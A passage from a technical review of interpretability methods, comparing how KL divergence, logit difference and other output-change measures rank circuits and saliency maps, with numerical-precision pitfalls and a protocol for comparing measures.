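They scored each circuit on 100 prompts and then measured its behaviour on 100 others. Behaviour usually meant how often the circuit gave the same answer as the full model, including the model's mistakes. For the year task, it meant how often the circuit chose a later year. A measure misranks a pair if it gives the better score to the circuit with the worse behaviour:

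behaviour(B) > behaviour(W), but score(W) > score(B)

The three scores, all computed from the same runs of the same circuits, were negative KL divergence from the full model, logit difference and probability difference. Logit difference was the average logit of the correct answers minus the average logit of the wrong ones. Probability difference was the total probability of the correct answers minus the total probability of the wrong ones.

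To run a circuit, they replaced the signals on all excluded edges with activations from another prompt, average activations or zeros. The behaviour test always used activations from other prompts. The table gives the misranking rates for circuits found by EAP, EAP-IG, ACDC and a method that learns a mask over edges:

| Models | Replacement when scoring | KL divergence | Logit difference | Probability difference |
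|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | Another prompt | 18.0% | 16.4% | 17.6% |
| Pretrained | Average | 27.6% | 27.0% | 30.4% |
| Pretrained | Zero | 41.2% | 38.2% | 39.9% |
| Synthetic | Another prompt | 8.7% | 21.7% | 7.4% |
| Synthetic | Average | 12.0% | 23.0% | 10.5% |
| Synthetic | Zero | 28.9% | 27.0% | 26.9% |

For the pretrained models, the choice of measure changed the rate by at most 3.4 percentage points, while replacing activations with zeros instead of another prompt's activations raised it by about 22 points. Logit difference did much worse than the other measures on the synthetic models, except when activations were replaced with zeros.

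The similar averages hide large differences on particular tasks. In another experiment, Geng and colleagues took published circuits and replaced some of their components with others from outside the circuit. The misranking rates for these edited circuits included:

| Task and replacement | KL divergence | Logit difference | Probability difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names, zero | 19.5% | 78.7% | 74.4% |
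| Later year, zero | 53.4% | 24.6% | 29.7% |
| Python documentation, another prompt | 5.6% | 6.3% | 52.9% |

Choosing by logit difference on the name task would have been much worse than choosing at random. On the year task, KL divergence was the worst of the three measures. No measure was best on every task, so a good result on one task is weak evidence for using the same measure on another.

Changing the measure changes which circuits rank highest, but it mostly exchanges one set of errors for another. Across all three replacements, KL divergence misranked 4,618 of 15,948 comparisons between discovered circuits in the pretrained models. Switching to logit difference would remove 2,301 of these errors and add 2,017 new ones. All three measures misranked the same 1,354 comparisons. A majority vote among the three would still misrank at least 25% of comparisons, compared with 27% for logit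 difference alone.

But many of the errors are small. When the replacements came from other prompts, the median loss from a KL misranking in the pretrained models was 0.67 percentage points. Each circuit ran on 100 prompts with three sets of replacements, so in a task with one answer per prompt, this is a difference of two answers in 300. Only 36 of the 959 misrankings led to a loss of 5 points or more, and many of the others could be due to chance. The failures with zeros are harder to attribute to chance, since 506 of 2,192 led to a loss of at least 5 points.

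A misranking also doesn't always mean that the circuit with the lower KL divergence is the worse explanation. Suppose the model gives "Mary" a probability of 0.52 and "John" 0.48. One circuit gives them 0.49 and 0.51, and another gives them 0.95 and 0.05. The first has a KL divergence of 0.002 and the second 0.77, but only the second gives the same answer as the model. If we want to explain the model's uncertainty, the first circuit is better. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that ranking circuits by how closely their distributions match the model's can give different results from ranking them by whether their answers match.

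They argue that the replacements themselves cause many of the errors, because the remaining components receive inputs they wouldn't normally get. To test this, they took 100 pairs that KL divergence had misranked and restored some of the full model's signals on the excluded edges. In 96 pairs, they found a restoration that reversed the ranking both on the prompts used for the search and on new ones. In 60 pairs, restoring about 5% of the groups of excluded edges was enough.

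This is good evidence that the replacements can change which circuit scores best, but weaker evidence that they are the main cause, because the search made up to 50 attempts per pair and had no matched random controls. The error rates may also be higher with average activations and zeros simply because the scoring and behaviour tests used different replacements in those cases.

The misranking rates apply to choosing between finished circuits. Geng and colleagues did not repeat the searches with each measure, so their results don't show whether ACDC would have found better circuits with logit difference. Conmy and colleagues' comparison is more direct evidence on that question, but it covers fewer tasks.

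### Variation from prompts and repeated searches

Before attributing a difference between two circuits to the measure, we need to know how much circuits vary under the same measure. Wu and colleagues studied this mainly with probability difference, after having numerical problems with KL divergence. They found circuits for subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small, using prompts built from different sentence templates. The templates formed two groups, with circuits sharing many edges within a group but almost none across groups.

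Drawing new prompts from the same template also changes the circuit. Wu and colleagues reduced this variation by modifying EAP-IG to weight the gradient at each point by how far the activation moves before the next point, instead of weighting every point equally. Circuits from different samples of 1,000 prompts then overlapped at least as much as with EAP-IG, and often more.

Some variation in faithfulness comes from how researchers turn an output change into a score. Wu and colleagues divide the circuit's change in probability difference between the corrupted and clean prompts by the full model's change, and define unfaithfulness as this ratio's distance from 1. As with the normalised logit difference, dividing by a very small change inflates the score. Wu and colleagues attribute extremely poor scores on individual prompts largely to this effect, so such scores don't necessarily mean the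 circuit is bad.

Circuits with different edges can also do the same job. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) ran ACDC on five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, using a task where the model copies a token from earlier in the prompt. They varied how common the tokens were in the training data and found 75 circuits, including three from repeated searches for each model and type of token. The circuits differed between types of token and between repeated searches, but edges found with one type of token generally also worked for the others. In every model above 70 million parameters, the edges shared across most types of token recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

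How researchers run the finished circuit can matter even more. Some keep every outgoing edge of any component that has a selected outgoing edge, while others keep only the selected edges. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that the first approach raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points, because the tested circuit included many edges that the search had rejected.

These studies used different models, tasks and scores, so we can't use their results to determine how much of the variation comes from the measure, the prompts or the replacements. But they show that two searches can find different circuits even when they use the same measure. If ACDC finds different edges with KL divergence and logit difference, this is evidence about the measures only if the two sets of edges differ more than those from repeated searches with either measure. Even then, both circuits may implement the same computation,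 which we can check by testing them on the same new prompts.

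## Checking the numbers and testing whether the choice mattered

Two measures can give different explanations because they respond to different changes in the output, but also because one of the values is wrong or depends on something other than the perturbation. Three studies describe such problems with KL divergence.

### Rounding errors in small KL values

KL divergence cannot be negative, but users of PyTorch, a widely used neural network library, have reported negative values since 2019. Yang and colleagues trace them to rounding. A small KL divergence is the sum of much larger positive and negative terms that nearly cancel. Suppose a perturbation of the dog photograph raises the dog logit by 0.0001. The dog term in KL(p‖q) is then about −0.0000115, the wolf and cat terms add up to about +0.0000115, and the total is 0.0000000006. Rounding the wolf log-probability to 32 bits can change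 it by about 0.0000001, enough to shift the total by more than 20 times its true value.

In 32-bit arithmetic, the computed KL divergence is mostly noise when the true value is about 0.00000006 or less. In FP16, a 16-bit format, the threshold is about 0.0005. Replacing negative results with zero, as is usually advised, leaves the inaccurate positive values unchanged.

Yang and colleagues rewrite the sum so that nothing cancels between classes. With w_k = ln(p_k/q_k), they compute

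KL(p‖q) = Σ q_k (w_k exp(w_k) − exp(w_k) + 1)

This method adds q_k − p_k to each term of the usual formula. These additions sum to zero over all classes, so the total stays the same, but no term can now be negative. The method also calculates w_k from differences between the logits, because rounding the two log-probabilities loses the information needed.

It is simpler to convert the logits to 64 bits before applying the softmax. With this change, PyTorch's ordinary functions matched the reference values to within one part in a million in one of the paper's tests on a language model. Converting the probabilities after the softmax instead does not help, because they are already rounded. In FP16, about 38% of that model's probabilities became exactly zero, and one PyTorch function returned an infinite KL divergence for almost every token.

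### What rounding does to circuit scores

To see whether these errors affect circuits, Yang and colleagues scored the edges of GPT-2 models by removing them one at a time, as ACDC does, but restored each edge before testing the next. They compared the scores from a circuit-search library with a 64-bit calculation from the same logits. They counted a score as wrong if it was negative or differed from the 64-bit value by more than 10%.

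| Task and model | Precision | Wrong scores | Rank correlation | Top 1,000 edges recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names, GPT-2 small | 32-bit | 19.3% | 0.999 | 100% |
| Names, GPT-2 small | FP16 | 81.4% | 0.74 | 96.3% |
| Names, GPT-2 small | BF16 | 2.5% | 0.99 | 84.9% |
| Later year, GPT-2 small | 32-bit | 45.8% | 0.97 | 100% |
| Later year, GPT-2 small | FP16 | 6.8% | 0.95 | 69.8% |
| Names, GPT-2 medium | 32-bit | 58.8% | 0.94 | 100% |
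| Names, GPT-2 medium | FP16 | 81.1% | 0.47 | 37.5% |

(BF16 is another 16-bit format, common in large models. The GPT-2 medium results come from a 13% sample of its edges.)

With KL divergence in 32-bit arithmetic, 19.3% of the 32,477 edges had wrong scores, but the true scores of those edges were all below 0.000001. A threshold of 0.0001 would select the same edges for the circuit with or without the errors, and the ACDC thresholds discussed earlier were all higher than that. The errors matter if someone compares two unimportant edges, or reads a negative score as evidence that removing an edge brought the output closer to the original.

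The FP16 errors are more serious, and replacing negative values with zero would hardly reduce them, because only 3 of the roughly 26,000 wrong scores on the name task were negative. A better KL formula would not fully solve the problem either, because rounding inside the network also changes the logits. The median edge score was 0.00021 in FP16 but 0.0000009 in 32-bit, so most FP16 scores were noise from the network's own calculation. Even when the KL divergence was calculated accurately, the FP16 ranking had a correlation of only 0.63 with the 32-bit ranking. Anyone ranking small effects should therefore run the network in 32-bit if possible.

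Correcting the formula also made little difference to a full ACDC search, where each removal affects all later ones. The corrected 16-bit circuits matched the 32-bit circuit on at most 3.3% more edges.

### Nearly certain answers

KL divergence can be hard to interpret even when the calculation is accurate. Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, studied whether a language model's answer depends on its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. They stopped the answer tokens from attending to the prompt and measured the KL divergence between the original answer distribution and the new one. A large value was supposed to show that the model took information directly from the prompt, without putting it in the reasoning.

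They applied this to a code-repair model they had trained until its answers were nearly deterministic. The KL divergence depended strongly on the entropy of the original answer distribution, a measure of the model's uncertainty, but did not consistently rise or fall with entropy. Someone comparing two programs could therefore conclude that the model bypassed its reasoning more on one of them, when it was only more certain of its answer for one than for the other.

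The behaviour of KL(p‖q) at extreme probabilities suggests two reasons. KL keeps growing after the model has switched away from a confident answer, and it barely changes when the answer stays nearly certain. Jia and colleagues do not test these explanations separately.

The researchers prefer a gradient-based measure, which varied more smoothly with entropy. It is the summed size of the answer loss's gradients at the prompt tokens, divided by the same sum over all tokens. It therefore doesn't change if every gradient is scaled by the same factor. Some of its stability may come from this division, so the comparison doesn't show that gradients are generally more reliable than KL divergence.

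In another test, they hid the reasoning, rather than the prompt, from the answer. They used difficult science questions on which a hint had changed the model's answer. According to four language model judges, Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint's influence in 89.4% of cases and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B in 54.3%. Yet hiding the reasoning produced a smaller KL divergence for Qwen3-8B, when it should have produced a larger one. A reader with only the KL values would have wrongly picked DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B as the more faithful model.

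This is weak evidence against KL divergence, because a measure unrelated to faithfulness would rank two models correctly half the time. A model can also acknowledge a hint without relying on its written reasoning. Jia and colleagues still use KL divergence as a secondary measure. We can reduce the problem by plotting KL divergence against the entropy of the original output, or by comparing only inputs with similar entropy.

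### Steps created by the measure

A KL divergence curve can also make a network seem to correct small errors when it may not. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* studies activation plateaus, regions where moving an activation hardly changes the output, which might show that the network corrects small errors. As mentioned earlier, KL divergence rose in a step even under a linear perturbation of the final layer, where the network has almost no computation left to correct an error.

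A model with two possible answers shows how this can happen. Suppose the logits move in a straight line from (8, 0) to (0, 8):

| Share of the way | Logits | KL(p‖q) | L2 distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25% | 6, 2 | 0.016 | 0.025 |
| 50% | 4, 4 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| 75% | 2, 6 | 4.0 | 1.39 |
| 100% | 0, 8 | 8.0 | 1.41 |

Both measures start flat, even though the logits change at a constant rate. The L2 distance curve looks even more like a step because it also levels off at the end. Replacing KL divergence with another probability-based measure would therefore not remove the false plateau. The GPT-2 researchers instead used the Euclidean distance between final-layer activations, taken before the softmax.

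KL divergence also doesn't fully explain the plateaus. Under the Euclidean distance, the curves for perturbations at layer 1 rose from the start, typically in a roughly straight line, before rising much more sharply. The researchers moved activations towards four kinds of target: activations from other text, random points, and two kinds of artificial activation. Out of 100 steps, the steepest rise came 4 to 6 steps later under KL divergence, but the order of the four targets was the same. Their main comparison therefore didn't depend on the measure, even though the shape of the curves did. Repeating a perturbation at the final layer takes little compute and shows how much of a curve's shape comes from the softmax and the measure.

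### A protocol for comparing measures

The following procedure tests whether the choice of measure changed an explanation:

1. Run the network on the original and perturbed inputs, and store all the logits in the precision in which the network produced them.
2. Calculate several measures from the stored logits.
3. Rank the features by each measure, and compare the rankings by rank correlation and top-k overlap.
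4. Inspect the logits for the features whose ranks differ most.
5. Repeat the runs with new random masks, replacements or prompts, to see how much the ranking changes when the measure stays the same.
6. Test the top features with a measure that was not used to choose them.

Storing the logits means that every measure uses the same perturbations. It also takes far less computation than running the network again for each measure. However, the files can be large. For one prompt, the logits for all 32,477 GPT-2 edges would take about 6.5 gigabytes with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens. In that case, it is easier to calculate all the measures during the run and save only the results, along with the full logits for a few edges.

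The measures in step 2 should differ in which aspects of the output change they ignore. KL divergence and Jensen-Shannon divergence rank small perturbations almost identically, so their agreement is very little evidence that the choice of measure doesn't matter. A more useful set for a classifier would be the signed change in the predicted label's log-odds, squared label error, total variation and KL(p‖q). For a language model with two answers of interest, logit difference could replace the log-odds.

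Spearman's rank correlation is the usual choice for step 3. It is 1 if two rankings are the same and −1 if one reverses the other. If there are n features and no ties, and d is the difference between a feature's two ranks, it equals

1 − 6Σd²/[n(n² − 1)]

Top-k overlap is the share of the k highest-ranked features that two rankings have in common. Both correlation and top-k overlap are needed, because a higher correlation doesn't guarantee a higher overlap. In the circuit scores, the FP16 ranking for the name task had a correlation of only 0.74 but recovered 96.3% of the top 1,000 edges, while the one for the year task had a correlation of 0.95 but recovered only 69.8%. Overlap matters more if readers will see only the top features.

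Step 5 is important because some explanations vary a lot even when the measure stays the same. RISE, for example, covers random parts of an image thousands of times and averages the class score. *Evaluating Input Perturbation Methods for Interpreting CNNs and Saliency Map Comparison* (2021) ran it three times per image, each time with 32,768 new masks, and the three maps converged for only 389 of 1,000 images. *RISE* (2018), which introduced the method, also acknowledges that its maps can be noisy, especially when objects vary in size. If two measures disagree less than two runs with the same measure do, there is no reason to think the choice of measure matters.

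We can estimate the noise in KL divergence by running the network again without perturbation. Yang and colleagues ran the same language model on the same text with batch sizes of 1 and 8, which should not affect the output. The KL divergence between the two runs was 0.00000000006 in 32-bit precision, 0.000018 in FP16 and 0.0011 in BF16. Using a different implementation of attention raised the BF16 figure to 0.039. An effect of 0.001 in BF16 could therefore be entirely due to rounding, unless it is consistent over many inputs.

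### Five features of the dog photograph

Suppose we cover five regions of the dog photograph one at a time. The original logits are 4 for dog, 2 for wolf and 0 for cat, which give a dog probability of 0.867. The numbers in brackets are ranks.

| Covered region | New logits | Dog probability | Squared logit error | Squared label error | KL(p‖q) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snout | 3, 2.5, 0 | 0.604 | 1.00 (3) | 0.0692 (1) | 0.170 (2) |
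| Ear | 3.2, 2, 0 | 0.745 | 0.64 (4) | 0.0148 (2) | 0.045 (4) |
| Cat's tail | 5.2, 2, 0 | 0.956 | 1.44 (2) | 0.0079 (3) | 0.062 (3) |
| Trees | 4, 0, 1.8 | 0.886 | 0 (5) | 0.0004 (4) | 0.185 (1) |
| Grass | 2.5, 0.5, −1.5 | 0.867 | 2.25 (1) | 0 (5) | 0 (5) |

Each measure ranks a different region first. The rank correlation is 0.30 between squared label error and KL divergence, −0.30 between squared logit error and squared label error, and −0.70 between squared logit error and KL divergence. The top two regions by squared label error and the top two by KL divergence share only the snout, and neither pair includes any of the top two by squared logit error. Correlations from five features are too unstable to mean much by themselves, so we inspect the logits.

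The grass ranks first by squared logit error only because covering it lowers every logit by 1.5. This doesn't change the prediction, so we can ignore that rank. Covering the trees mostly moves probability from wolf to cat, so the trees matter if we want to explain the whole distribution, but hardly at all if we want to know why the network chose "dog".

The ear and the tail swap ranks for a different reason. Covering the tail changes the dog logit more than covering the ear does, but the dog probability was already high and had little room to rise. The log-odds of "dog" fall by 0.8 without the ear and rise by 1.2 without the tail. A signed score would also show that the ear supports "dog" and the tail counts against it, which none of the three measures in the table can do.

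For step 6, we can cover the top two regions from each ranking together and see whether the predicted label changes. If their effects on the logits add up, the results are:

| Ranking | Regions covered | New logits | Predicted label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared logit error | Grass, tail | 3.7, 0.5, −1.5 | Dog |
| Squared label error | Snout, ear | 2.2, 2.5, 0 | Wolf |
| KL(p‖q) | Trees, snout | 3, 0.5, 1.8 | Dog |

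Squared label error found the two regions that the label depends on. This doesn't make it the best measure in general, because the test covered only the label. If we wanted to know which regions keep wolf more likely than cat, the trees would be the right answer, and KL divergence would have found them. Even if the measures had agreed, they could all have been wrong, since several measures can misrank the same pair of circuits.

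### Masks and circuits from separate searches

When the measure guides the search, as in mask optimisation or ACDC, we have to repeat the search for every measure and then compare the finished masks or circuits. Stored logits are not enough, because the search tries different perturbations under each measure.

Explanations produced with different measures should be the same size before they are compared. For masks, this requires adjusting λ separately for each measure. The published comparison of four measures in CartoonX does not report this step. For circuits, it requires comparing circuits with the same number of edges rather than circuits found with the same threshold.

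We can then score every finished mask with every measure, using the same random replacements. Among masks of the same size, each should score lowest on the measure used to find it. If the mask found with KL divergence scores lower on both KL divergence and squared label error than the mask found with squared label error, the search with squared label error probably stopped too early, perhaps because the gradient was almost zero. The two masks would then differ because of the optimisation, even if both measures favour the same one.

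Each mask has an advantage when we judge it by the measure used to find it, so the final comparison needs a different measure. We could check how often each mask preserves the predicted label when a different kind of filler replaces the hidden parts. This also tests whether the masks work only with the noise used in the search.

### Details that change the reported value

Published KL values are comparable only if papers describe how they calculated them:

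- **Log base.** Natural logarithms give KL divergence in nats, and base 2 gives it in bits. One nat is 1.44 bits. The base cannot change a ranking, but it does change the meaning of a threshold. An ACDC threshold of 0.0575 nats equals 0.083 bits.
- **Direction.** PyTorch's kl_div function takes the log-probabilities of q first and the probabilities of p second, so the order in the code is the reverse of the order in KL(p‖q). Swapping them by accident gives a plausible number for a different quantity.
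- **Precision.** Papers should give the precision of the network, of the stored logits and of the KL calculation. When Yang and colleagues converted FP16 logits to BF16 before comparing a model with its 8-bit copies, the reported KL values were 31% to 124% off.
- **Averaging order.** Suppose a perturbation changes an answer's probability from 0.5 to 0.9 on one prompt and from 0.5 to 0.1 on another. The KL divergence is 0.51 on each prompt, so the mean is 0.51. If we average the distributions first, the KL divergence is 0.

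With its "mean" setting, PyTorch's kl_div divides by the number of classes as well as the number of inputs, so with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a true average of 0.5 becomes 0.00001. Numbers this small can round to zero in FP16. Yang and colleagues corrected for the vocabulary size, but the KL divergence between a model and an 8-bit copy still ranged from 0 to 58% of its true value, depending on how many rows they passed to the function at once. The "batchmean" setting divides only by the number of inputs and avoids this problem.

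The perturbation settings also matter. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) recommends that researchers who use RISE report the number, size and stride of the masks, compare the map with those from other methods, and test its faithfulness separately. Researchers should also report the output-change measure.

### How much other design choices matter

The measure is one of many choices, and others may have larger effects. Pihlgren and Främling (2024) varied five parts of the RISE procedure in *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality More Than the Choice of Perturbation-based*. They tested more than 300 combinations on three image networks and 1,000 photographs, which took nearly a billion runs of the networks.

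They evaluated each explanation by covering an image in ten steps, once starting with the least important pixels and once starting with the most important. The score is the difference between the two runs' average outputs for the originally predicted class, as a percentage. A good explanation scores high because the prediction holds when unimportant pixels are covered but not when important ones are.

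| Setting | PDA | LIME | SHAP | RISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square grid, one score per segment | 14.9 | 15.0 | 14.6 | 15.8 |
| SLIC, one score per segment | 17.1 | 17.4 | 17.5 | 18.0 |
| SLIC, one score per pixel | 17.6 | 18.2 | 18.3 | 18.8 |
| 50 random masks | 16.0 | 6.8 | 6.8 | 16.0 |
| 400 random masks | 22.9 | 24.1 | 22.3 | 22.9 |
| 4,000 or 8,000 random masks | 25.6 | 25.8 | 24.0 | 25.6 |

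SLIC divides the image into segments of similar colour instead of squares. Using SLIC with one score per segment raised the results by 2.2 to 2.9 points, while changing the formula within either of the first two rows changed them by at most 1.2 points. The number of masks had an even larger effect.

Pihlgren and Främling did not vary the output-change measure, so their results are not evidence that it hardly matters. Their columns summarise the same number, the network's output for its top class, in different ways. RISE takes the average output when a segment is visible, as Covert and colleagues also describe it. PDA takes the average fall in output when the segment is covered. LIME fits a linear model to the outputs, and SHAP fits one with different weights. In the three-part scheme of Covert and colleagues, the study varied the summary and kept the model behaviour fixed. PDA could originally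 use probability or log-odds scores, but the study used only the plain difference in output.

Even for the summary, the small average effect is partly due to the design, because all the formulas gave the same score in three of the eight sampling settings. When each mask covers only one segment, for example, every formula ranks the segments in the same order. The choice mattered much more with 50 random masks, where LIME and SHAP scored 9.2 points lower than the other two. A linear model with about 49 segments and a constant has about as many unknowns as there are masks, so it probably fitted noise.

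The study still gives a good reason to fix the segmentation, the sampling and the number of masks before comparing measures. Someone who compared squared label error on a square grid with KL divergence on SLIC segments could easily mistake an effect of the segments for an effect of the measure. Adding the measure as a sixth factor would require few extra runs to produce the maps, since every measure can use the same stored logits, but evaluating the new maps would require running the networks again. It would also require a second score, because the existing one tracks only the top class and would not be higher for a map that correctly showed what separates the other classes.
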